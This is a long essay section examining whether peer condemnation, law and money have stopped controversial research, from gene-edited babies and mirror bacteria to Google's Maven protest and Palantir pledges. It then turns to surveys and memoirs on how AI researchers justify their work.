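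In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. His peers had already condemned the idea. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the risks were understood and society broadly agreed. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some told him they disapproved, but none alerted the public. He apparently expected fame, so he may have thought a success would end his colleagues' disapproval.

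More than 100 Chinese scientists denounced He Jiankui's experiment with gene-edited babies almost at once. His university fired him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos. In the United States, Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering trials that would do so.

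Condemnation from other scientists didn't deter everyone, even after the scandal. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, said that he wanted to implant edited embryos too. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not go ahead. He Jiankui returned to gene-editing research after his release in 2022. Through 2025 no other researcher announced the birth of an edited child, but the scientific consensus probably deserves little of the credit, because it had failed to prevent the first births and governments had then intervened.

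In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among its backers. The company said it would not start pregnancies until the method was safe. That same year several professional societies called for a ten-year moratorium on using the technique. Scientists had not softened their position, so the new companies suggest that disapproval has less effect when someone will pay for the work. But editing methods had also become more precise, which weakened one of the main objections.

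### Mirror life

The best example of scientists voluntarily giving up research concerns mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical. Many of life's molecules can take either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. They might infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems could not recognise them, and few natural predators could digest them.

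At first biologists were keen to make mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, by the journalist Stephen Ornes, describes a February 2019 meeting at which some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a leading candidate. The foundation awarded two related grants that year, worth nearly $4 million in total, according to Particle News.

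The doubts began partly outside the field. Ornes reports that someone on the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, suggested looking into the risks, and that in 2019 the funder began supporting work by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. Synthetic biologists also grew less enthusiastic as they described their plans to scientists in other fields, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Ecologists and immunologists could see dangers that synthetic biologists had no reason to think about.

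In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science*, alongside a long technical report, that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of the scientists had worked towards creating such bacteria before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. John Glass, a synthetic biologist among the 38, told Scientific American that none of them could think of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

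These researchers were persuaded more than condemned. Their critics were colleagues with relevant expertise who began by asking questions, and nobody had picketed their homes or called them evil. Those who gave up the goal then became its most credible critics. They also had little to lose by stopping. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some scientists think mirror organisms are still more than ten years away, and a biologist who drops that goal can keep the laboratory, the students and most of the methods.

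Funders and international bodies soon supported the warning. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a global moratorium, according to ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a step towards government action. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge the United States to start on legislation and treaties now because both take a long time.

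So far, scientists appear to have kept to this restraint. The Biologist reported in February 2026 that the people who wrote the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Think Global Health also knows of no scientist who still has that aim. Neither report rules out a secret project. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) still described such organisms as hypothetical and reported progress on ways to detect them.

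Scientists have agreed not to create mirror life, which nobody can yet make, but they disagree about the research that could lead to it, which some of them already do. Mirror-image proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which could make them good drugs, and some laboratories specialise in them. Ting Zhu, who runs one in China, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 against stopping this research, just before meetings where scientists were due to debate how far the limits should go. The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", according to BBC Science Focus. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, though most experts quoted there expect creating mirror life to take between one and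 three decades.

Not everyone accepts the danger either. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones and doubts the value of raising an alarm so early. But a large advantage of raising it early is that almost nobody has to change jobs to heed it.

### A cancelled balloon flight

Critics can also stop research without persuading the scientists doing it. In an experiment called SCoPEx, a Harvard team wanted to release a kilogram or two of chalk dust from a balloon in the stratosphere to learn how such particles might cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In 2021 the team planned a first flight from northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups objected that the technology was too dangerous to develop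 and that nobody had consulted them. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without flying the experiment.

The objectors had no power over the scientists' careers, but their influence over a state-owned company was enough to stop the experiment, because the company had little to gain from the flight and a reputation to protect. The case resembles that of the hospital that forbids its doctors to perform abortions. The researchers were still free to work elsewhere, and research in the field continued. David Keith, one of the project's leaders, moved to the University of Chicago in 2023 to build a larger programme on the same subject. In 2025 a British government agency set aside about £57 million for research that included outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a private company developing reflective particles, raised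 $60 million.

### What separates the cases

The table sets the seven cases side by side. "Held" means that people largely refrained from the work, whatever their reasons.

| Case | Main critics | Law and funders | Money at stake | Field already built? | Did restraint hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | A few insiders | Government paid for the work | Huge | Under construction | No |
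| SDI boycott | Peers | Government paid, Congress trimmed | $26 billion planned | Partly, in weapons and engineering laboratories | No, despite many refusals |
| Livermore | Outsiders, including churches | Government paid for the work | Billions | Yes | No |
| Human cloning | Peers and outsiders | Bans and funding limits from the start | Little | No | Yes |
| Edited babies | Mostly peers | Patchy before 2018, stricter afterwards | Little, now growing | Methods existed, clinics did not | Broken in 2018, then held through 2025 |
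| Mirror life | Peers | Some funders refuse, few specific laws | A few million dollars | No | Yes, so far |
| SCoPEx | Outsiders | No ban, launch company withdrew | Little, now growing | No | For one experiment |

Condemnation by peers does not distinguish well between the research that scientists abandoned and the research they continued. Academics condemned SDI about as thoroughly as they condemn anything, and engineers still sought its funding. Peers did matter for mirror life, where they gave the synthetic biologists facts they lacked. The physicists who opposed SDI had arguments too, but the engineers who took the contracts could accept all of them and still want funding for work such as growing crystals.

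Law and funding better explain whether researchers stopped. In every case where restraint held, some institution refused permission or money, and a government paid for the work in all three weapons programmes. The sequence in genome editing also supports this, since peer disapproval failed in 2018 and restraint held after He Jiankui went to prison. But researchers have held back from mirror life with almost no law against it. Private funders' refusals probably helped, although they came after the leading researchers had changed their minds.

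Scientists are also more likely to abandon condemned research if the field does not yet exist. This explains why biologists agree about mirror bacteria but argue about mirror proteins. SDI fits this pattern less well, because no space shield existed in 1985. However, the programme could hire from existing laboratories and engineering departments, and a new project is difficult to boycott if it needs only ordinary skills.

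Money fits the cases best, though only by a narrow margin. The planned SDI budget was more than 6,000 times the value of the two mirror-life grants. Money also explains changes within a case, which the other factors do not. Scientists kept condemning edited babies and environmental groups kept opposing solar geoengineering, but companies entered both fields once investors offered tens of millions of dollars. Money can also create the other conditions by building the field, giving people careers to lose, and giving governments a reason not to pass a ban.

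Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of money from that of rivalry. The costly programmes were all American weapons projects, and their scientists feared that Germany or the Soviet Union would get ahead. That fear may have produced both the budgets and the willingness to stay. But most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed after the German threat had gone, which suggests that fear of a rival was not the whole explanation. Where restraint held, scientists may have given up only work they did not much want to do, in which case the condemnation added little. Mirror life is the best evidence against this, since the researchers had wanted to work on it and had won grants to do so.

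Frontier AI resembles the weapons programmes in its funding, its established workforce and the fear of a foreign rival. Critics who want an outcome closer to that of mirror life would have to choose a kind of AI research that nobody is yet paid to do, and persuade the people most likely to start it not to.

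## Has moral pressure moved technology workers before?

Software engineers are more like AI researchers than weapons physicists are. They work for private employers, earn a lot and, at least until the layoffs of the 2020s, could easily find another job. In 2018 and 2019, critics condemned work at Google, Facebook and Palantir. Google's employees won a change in company policy that lasted more than six years. There is much less evidence that many people at any of the three companies changed jobs.

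### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense launched Project Maven to develop software that recognises objects in images, including drone footage. Google received an 18-month contract to work on it. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 saying that "Google should not be in the business of war". Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) reported nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations, so more than 300 people signed for every one who left. One of those who resigned complained about how the company had treated people's concerns, which in Hirschman's terms is a turn to exit after voice had failed.

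The signers wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately and refuse all future military work. Google partly met both demands. It said it would not renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons. AFP's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported that the company would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google acknowledged it would have to pass up some government contracts.

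A dozen departures can't have done much harm to a company with tens of thousands of employees, so managers were probably more worried about what the other signers would do next. They could also meet much of the demand without damaging Google's main business, advertising. A frontier AI company whose staff asked it to stop training more capable models would have to give up far more to comply. Even narrow demands sometimes fail. In 2018, Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing project, but it bid anyway and won.

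Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, which Google's chief executive had attended. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition over it. In its new principles, Google promises to respect international law and to weigh benefits against risks, but it no longer rules out weapons.

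Google had started moving back towards the military before it dropped the pledge. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes how other large technology companies competed for Pentagon work after Google left Maven, and Google then re-entered the market through a new public-sector division. In 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite a protest letter from nearly 600 employees.

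In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, attributed the decline in staff influence to layoffs, cost-cutting and managers' hope that AI might replace engineers. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. If she is right, the later protest failed partly because the Maven protest had succeeded.

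So the protest kept Google out of some military work for several years, but it did not keep AI out of the military, because other firms, including Palantir, took over the work on Maven. It also shows very little about careers, because we don't know what most of the dozen employees who left did next. They may have built similar technology for an employer they liked better. We also don't know how many people stayed only because Google gave way.

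### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political research firm, had misappropriated the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. About a year later, the broadcaster CNBC reported that graduates were turning Facebook down. The share of candidates from top universities who accepted its full-time offers had fallen from 85 percent to between 35 and 55 percent, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Struggles to Recruit Top Talent After Scandal-Filled Year (Report)*. Carnegie Mellon University was at the bottom of that range. Acceptance among software engineers fell from about 90 percent in late 2016 to about 50 percent in early 2019.

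If these numbers are right, this is one of the largest reported effects of a scandal on technical recruitment. To hire 100 graduates, Facebook would have needed to make about 118 offers before the scandal and between 182 and 286 after it. But a company spokesman told Business Insider that "these numbers are totally wrong", without immediately saying what was wrong with them. CNBC's reporter stood by the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Facebook didn't settle the matter by publishing its own figures, which makes me somewhat more inclined to believe that the acceptance rate really fell, though companies rarely publish such data even when it is flattering.

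The cause is also uncertain. The figures for software engineers start in late 2016, more than a year before the scandal, so some of the fall may have come before it. Facebook's share price dropped sharply in the second half of 2018, which made the shares in its job offers less attractive. The people in these figures had already applied, in many cases probably after the scandal, and anyone who found the company repugnant would more likely not have applied. Some of those who declined may have wanted a Facebook offer mainly to bargain with another employer.

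Even if fewer candidates accepted its offers, Facebook did not run short of staff. Its workforce roughly doubled between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, and later shrank because the company laid people off. The effect on recruitment, if there was one, was therefore either brief or small enough for Facebook to offset by making more offers. Facebook may have had to hire less able people, but nobody has shown this. It's also hard to find any change in company policy that came from declined offers. Candidates who turn down jobs individually make no joint demand. The clearest pressure on Facebook's privacy practices came from the US Federal Trade Commission, which fined it $5 billion in 2019.

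### The Palantir pledge

The campaign against Palantir did have a clear demand. Palantir sells data-analysis software to customers including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations. VICE News' *College kids are vowing not to work for Palantir* reported that in September 2019 more than 1,200 students at 17 universities signed a pledge not to apply to Palantir, interview there or accept a job while it worked for ICE. #NoTechForICE's *Students vs ICE* later put the total at more than 3,000 students on more than 35 campuses.

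The students also tried to keep the company's recruiters away. They handed out leaflets at a Harvard career fair, according to #NoTechForICE's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir* (2019), and put up posters at other universities. On one day in November, campaigners held events at 16 universities in the United States and Britain. WITF's *#NoTechforICE Carnegie Mellon students urge university to bar Palantir from campus* (2019) reports that ICE had used Palantir's software that August in a workplace raid in Mississippi, where it arrested nearly 700 people.

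A few organisations did act. Mijente's *Students Pledge #NoTechForICE* reports that two conferences for women in technology dropped Palantir as a sponsor within days of each other, one of them the Grace Hopper Celebration, the largest of its kind. Universities had a small financial reason to be less responsive. Rosalie Chan reported that Palantir was paying a programme in Berkeley's computer science department $20,000 a year and one at Stanford $24,000 a year in return for access to students.

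Palantir itself did not yield to the pressure. Santa Clara University's *Stanford, Cal, Other College Students* (2019) quotes Irina Raicu, an ethicist there, as saying that the company had "doubled down" on its claim that working with the government was ethical and patriotic. In 2020 its chief executive, Alexander Karp, wrote that Palantir seemed to share fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values, and that "we have chosen sides". The company went public that autumn, and its revenue nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2024. It still works for ICE, which gave it a new contract in 2025.

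Karp's letter probably helped recruitment among people who already disliked the protesters. A company that other engineers condemn can attract staff by making them feel braver or more patriotic than the rest of the industry. The company then becomes harder to influence from inside, because the people most likely to object to its contracts no longer apply for jobs there.

No one seems to have checked which signers kept the promise. Most of them would never have worked at Palantir. If a tenth of the 3,000 would otherwise have applied, and the company would have hired one in twenty of those, it would have lost 15 engineers because of the pledge. The true number could be higher, because the protests may also have put off students who signed nothing, but even several times as many would be a small loss for a company that was hiring across many countries.

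### What AI professionals said they would do

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked AI professionals about refusing military work in the autumn of 2019, soon after the Maven protest. The researchers contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Fifty-nine percent supported Google's decision to leave Maven, and 9 percent opposed it.

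Of the researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons, three-quarters said that if their own organisation took it up, they would avoid the project, and 42 percent (31 percent of all the researchers) said they would resign or threaten to. A quarter of all the researchers said they would speak out publicly.

I doubt that the 31 percent figure predicts much, although losing that share of its researchers would be an enormous loss for any AI laboratory. The figure combines resigning with threatening to resign, and people who only threaten give up far less, particularly if the employer backs down. About 80 percent of the respondents worked in academia, where few people expect their department to start building autonomous weapons. Researchers who are angry enough about military AI to resign over it are presumably also more willing to fill in a survey about it.

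Aiken and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), surveyed people in industry, who were more likely to face the choice. They emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies in spring 2020 and got 160 replies, a response rate of 4 percent. A later CSET summary, *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, gives 164 replies and a rate of 1.4 percent. About 38 percent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

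The CSET team also described a contract that the respondent's employer might bid for, and varied its purpose at random. Predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States attracted 86 percent of those who read about it, compared with 42 percent for augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers. Each version had 19 to 27 readers, so one person could move a result by four or five percentage points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone. Across all versions, 20 percent said they would avoid the project. Public protest and resigning, or threatening to resign, were among the least popular responses.

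This response is much less defiant than the answers Zhang and colleagues got, partly because it concerned a headset rather than an autonomous weapon. But it fits the Maven episode, in which thousands of people objected and about a dozen left. Comparing those two numbers is somewhat unfair to the employees, since Google changed course before most of them had to decide whether to leave.

Two other findings from the CSET survey are more useful for judging moral pressure. The first is that discomfort with how the military might use their work was the downside of Pentagon projects that respondents most often said mattered to them personally. Relatively few picked negative reactions from their peers. People may not like to admit that they care what colleagues think, but the answers suggest, as the Zurich experiments did, that conscience influences people more than embarrassment does. The second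 is that 63 percent already worked for a company that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015, and only 17 percent said they always knew who was funding their projects, which they would need to know to refuse military work on moral grounds.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, later surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021 (Executive Gov, 2022), with a response rate of 1.1 percent. CSET reports that 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, but RAND did not ask what they would do about it. All three surveys predate ChatGPT, the race between frontier AI companies and the very large pay packages. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable sample of AI researchers the question about resigning since then, so the 31 percent figure describes a field that was smaller, more academic and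 less well paid than it is now.

### What students say and where they apply

A newer study, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), compares beliefs with behaviour, though among students. It surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked six factors by how much they mattered in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. Nearly all respondents attended universities that required some ethics teaching.

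A low ranking for ethics doesn't prove that it has no effect. Someone who would never work for an arms manufacturer might still put pay first when choosing among the employers she would consider. So the researchers also asked where people had applied. About 65 percent had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fewer applicants than most of the others, but so did Apple, so the difference is weak evidence that Meta's scandals had a lasting effect.

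When someone's applications conflicted with their stated concerns, the survey showed them examples of what the company had done. Only 55 percent of these people said explicitly they were now less likely to apply. Others said they needed to know more about the role, that every large company does such things, or that someone else would take the job. About a fifth of those who would not change their decision said prestige and salary mattered more. One student described the moral wage premium directly, saying their application was "contingent on how much they are willing to buy my morals from me".

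Many others did not think they could afford to refuse. One said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless, and several mentioned the collapse in openings for new graduates. These financial constraints may not affect a star researcher with four offers, but they probably affect many people deciding whether to enter the field. A weak job market makes moral pressure on those people less effective.

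The sample is small, and the volunteers may care more about social issues than other students do. A student can also apply to Amazon in ten minutes and refuse an offer later, so an application doesn't show that the student would take the job. Even so, the study measured something people had done, which the military surveys mostly did not.

The students also estimated how concerned others in their field were, and they generally guessed that others were less concerned than they were. About 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned about the military using their work, but respondents estimated that only 17 percent of the field felt that way. Violations of privacy strongly concerned 22 percent, and almost nobody thought this was the typical view. Students who would refuse such jobs if enough others did may therefore have more like-minded peers than they think. But if the volunteers were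 unusually concerned, their estimates of the rest of the field may be accurate.

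## How do AI researchers see themselves and their work?

AI researchers see themselves in at least seven ways. They may think of themselves as ordinary engineers, curious scientists, benefactors of humanity, or responsible insiders who keep worse people from winning. Others think they are only building what someone would build anyway, or are mainly trying to secure their own future, and a few don't mind whether humans stay in charge. Many seem to hold several of these views at once. How much an accusation hurts depends partly on these views. Someone who believes her research will help to cure cancer will hear the same criticism differently from someone who believes she is improving a search engine, and the criticism may not match how either sees herself.

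### Ordinary engineers

In the field as a whole, most researchers probably regard AI as a useful technology with the usual mixture of benefits and harms. The best evidence comes from O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, who ran what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted papers in any of four branches of AI. They got 4,260 usable responses, about 4 percent of the people they had invited. (The 7.6 percent response rate they report counts everyone who started the questionnaire.)

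Eighty-seven percent of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or balance them, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57 and 28 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the researchers, but 36 percent of the public, thought that AI could not improve people's lives. The two groups agreed much more about harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest.

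O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3.4 percent named an existential risk such as human extinction. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. About 5 percent worried most about hype, and 1.4 percent worried about nothing, including one who wrote that "it's just a software".

The 3.4 percent figure is easy to over-interpret. Someone can think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, as the typical researcher did in 2022, and still worry more about fake news, which she sees every day. The survey also had separate categories for worries about controlling AI, very advanced AI and safety in general. Adding them all would bring the total to 11 percent at most. Even that is a small minority, which suggests that most of these researchers don't often think they might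 be helping to cause human extinction.

The survey provides little evidence about researchers at frontier AI companies. Seventy-seven percent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so fewer than 1,000 worked in industry or government. Most of those presumably worked for companies that don't train frontier models. Researchers in firms were more likely than the others to say the public worries too much about AI. The sample also included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool. The answers date from mid-2024, so some respondents may be more worried now.

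An ordinary engineer who hears that AI researchers are risking everyone's lives will probably think the critic means somebody else. If she works on AI that reads X-rays, she may well be right. She may also dismiss the accusation as hype. One respondent complained that people treat AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

Many AI researchers care about the ethics of their field. Two-thirds of those surveyed agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, and most thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Many would therefore already agree with a critic who complained about stolen data or the power of a few companies. However, when researchers named their biggest worry, nearly a quarter of the answers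 were about how people use AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for what people do with it. Respondents who want creators to take responsibility may be thinking of large AI companies rather than themselves.

### What people say in private

There is much less evidence from inside the frontier companies. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish and post online from around 2022. Most of what we know about how their researchers see themselves therefore comes from private conversations and people who have left.

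Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, interviews AI researchers and, as she puts it, eavesdrops at house parties. For one project she spoke off the record with researchers at frontier companies, some of them friends and others strangers, for an hour each about what they expected AI to do to the world. She described their answers in an interview with 80,000 Hours but didn't say how many researchers she had spoken to. Nobody can check her account, and she can't know whether researchers who talk to writers at parties resemble those who don't.

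One advantage of Sun's method over a survey is that she could compare what people said in private with what they said on the record. In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), an essay for The New York Times, she reports that people in the industry were more worried about jobs in private but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". On-the-record interviews alone would have missed this. But people may exaggerate in private, because gloomy predictions are more interesting to talk about.

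The other main source is a memoir, Vendrov's *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), which describes working at the company between October 2022 and May 2023, when it had about forty people. He was in a junior role, wrote little down at the time and has changed some details to protect people's identities. He also warns that he remembers the emotional moments best. He had become a critic of Anthropic by the time he published the memoir, which may have affected which moments he chose. It's a good source for what one employee felt but a poor guide to the company today.

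### Curiosity

Vendrov recalls a lunch at which someone said they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. His teammate disagreed, saying some of them just thought the technology was "really cool" and wanted to build cool things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and they changed the subject.

The pause suggests that worry was the respectable reason for working at Anthropic and curiosity a slightly embarrassing one. At most technology companies, the reverse would be true. Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos also most often gave him curiosity as their reason for staying. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what most worried people about AI, one researcher replied, "I think the most interesting one is AGI."

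A curious scientist can agree with her critics that someone ought to worry about the consequences and still go back to her experiment. Criticism might affect her more if it made the work less enjoyable, for instance because colleagues she admired no longer wanted to discuss it. She may also be easier to sway than someone who stays because she believes in the work, since she can satisfy her curiosity in other ways, as biologists did when they gave up work on mirror bacteria. But some questions about the largest models can only be studied with a frontier company's computers.

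AI may become a bigger threat to this view of the job than any critic. The Information reported that researchers at a leading machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026 were anxious about what they would do if AI automated their work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told them that they would still supply the creative ideas while AI ran the experiments. That might reassure researchers who like having ideas more than those who like building things.

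### The benefactor

Many people at frontier AI companies think the dangers are real but that success would be worth the risk. Sun asked researchers why they were building something that frightened them, and thought this was probably the most common answer. They expect AI to cure diseases, make goods very cheap and free people from work they dislike. Some hope it will let people live forever.

To a researcher who believes AI could save sick people, a demand to stop sounds like a demand to let them die. She has already considered the danger, so hearing about it again gives her no new reason to quit. Sun says researchers at AI companies quite often put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 10 percent. After many conversations with people who work on AI, Thompson (2026) asked in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* why people would build something they think could destroy the world.

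The benefits of advanced AI could justify building it without justifying building it now. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, or an expected 800 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI ended death on the day it arrived, a delay would have to last about 13 years before that many people died during it. A shorter delay that removed the danger would prevent more deaths than it caused. This calculation counts only people alive today, and it overstates AI's benefits, since AI can't prevent every death. A benefactor could reply that a delay wouldn't make AI much safer, or that less careful people would carry on during it, but her case for hurrying would then depend more on those beliefs than on the cures.

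A researcher who sees herself as a benefactor may find it hard to answer the people she hopes to help. Sun points out that many researchers look forward to a universal basic income and endless leisure, whereas most Americans want to work and dislike the idea of a universal basic income. Many Americans don't want to live forever either. Sun blames the researchers' closed social world for this misunderstanding. Such a researcher might therefore be more bothered by the accusation that nobody asked for this future than by an accusation of recklessness.

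Sun also asked her interviewees what advice they would give an average American 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. They expected a painful few years in which many jobs would disappear. Researchers can feel bad for teenagers like this even if they believe that everyone will eventually be better off.

### The responsible insider

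Some researchers think the work is dangerous and that this is why careful people should do it. Anthropic is the company most associated with this view. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), Vendrov summarizes the belief that unites its staff as "we are the good guys" or, sometimes, "we are the responsible adults". In a scene he acknowledges inventing, the founders decide to start the company because "There is nobody else who can." That motive is close to what the company says about itself.

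Vendrov's own recruitment shows how attractive this can be. He was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI when an Anthropic co-founder took him aside. Vendrov said the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that they trusted him. Vendrov now thinks he decided to join at that moment.

Staff also made sacrifices that supported the company's view of itself. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had done, and he agreed, though he wasn't sure whether the job depended on it. When the office brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote that it made him uncomfortable and that he would have preferred rice and beans. People who have given up money for a cause probably won't be very receptive to a stranger who calls them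 greedy.

Researchers may agree with their critics about the facts, however. Carlsmith, the philosopher whom Holly Elmore called a sellout, joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In the essay announcing the move, he wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. According to Fortune, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Both men have already said that AI could kill everyone, but they dispute that they should therefore leave.

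Vendrov's main criticism is that the insider's standard is comparative. He thinks that people at Anthropic will generally do whatever makes the company more powerful, as long as they don't look like the bad guys, or at least look no worse than OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. He also thinks they sincerely want to be good in their own eyes and in the eyes of thinkers they admire, and have given up a lot for this. But a company can meet a comparative standard while getting worse, if its rivals get worse too. He compares this reasoning to defending the invasion of Iraq by saying that Saddam Hussein's regime was more evil than the American one.

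If AI researchers care most about the opinions of thinkers they admire, condemnation by an admired philosopher should affect them more than a protest outside the office. But their company can reduce that pressure by hiring the philosopher, and Vendrov notes that Anthropic keeps hiring the thinkers its staff admire.

He also writes in the memoir that by December 2022 he felt the company wasn't doing what mattered, but his colleagues were persuasive and he could never win the argument. He concluded that he had to work harder and find better evidence. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager told him to work more hours so that he could do those as well. In a company full of clever people who have thought about the ethics of their work, a new employee may take his unease as a sign that he hasn't understood something.

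One outsider's criticism did affect Vendrov. Someone he had never met asked on Twitter why OpenAI and Anthropic had both given their AI assistants the personality of a traumatised bureaucrat. Vendrov was still awake at two in the morning thinking about it, and wrote in his journal, "I don't know why this is bad but it is." The question was about a detail of the product he was helping to make and didn't accuse anyone of murder or greed. He had no answer ready. This is only one person's experience, and he was already unhappy, but it's the clearest case in the memoir of outside criticism changing how he saw his work.

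### "If I don't do it, they're going to do it"

Many researchers believe the replacement argument, whether or not it is true. Sun found a "pretty broad sense of techno-determinism" in the AI industry. People told her, in effect, that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did, and that if Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, argued in a blog post that we can only choose whether to hasten this revolution or wait for others to start it.

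In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51 percent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. This belief is often close to what people mean by the replacement argument, but to excuse her own part in the work, a researcher must also believe that AGI would arrive at about the same time, and be about as safe, without her. Even if AGI is inevitable, it could arrive years later if many researchers refused to work on it, and those years might matter a great deal if safety researchers used them well.

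The researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Inevitability alone is no reason to hurry, so these researchers probably also expect large benefits or want their own side to get there first. Yet they were also more likely to name extinction or the control of AI as their chief worry (about 5 percent, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable).

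A determinist may feel that an accusation of wrongdoing doesn't apply to her. If her choice makes no difference to what happens, blaming her for the result seems unfair, and resigning seems like an empty gesture. The Zurich experiments found that some people refuse such work anyway, but a determinist can regard their refusal as a luxury.

Her view fits badly with how the industry pays its best researchers. Sun argues that companies pay them so much because very few people can do this work, and that the beliefs of those few can therefore affect which technology gets built. A researcher who accepts a fortune for being hard to replace is in an awkward position to say that anyone else would have done the same. The claim is more plausible for a junior engineer among hundreds. How replaceable either of them is depends on the labour market, but both can find the argument comforting without knowing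 the answer.

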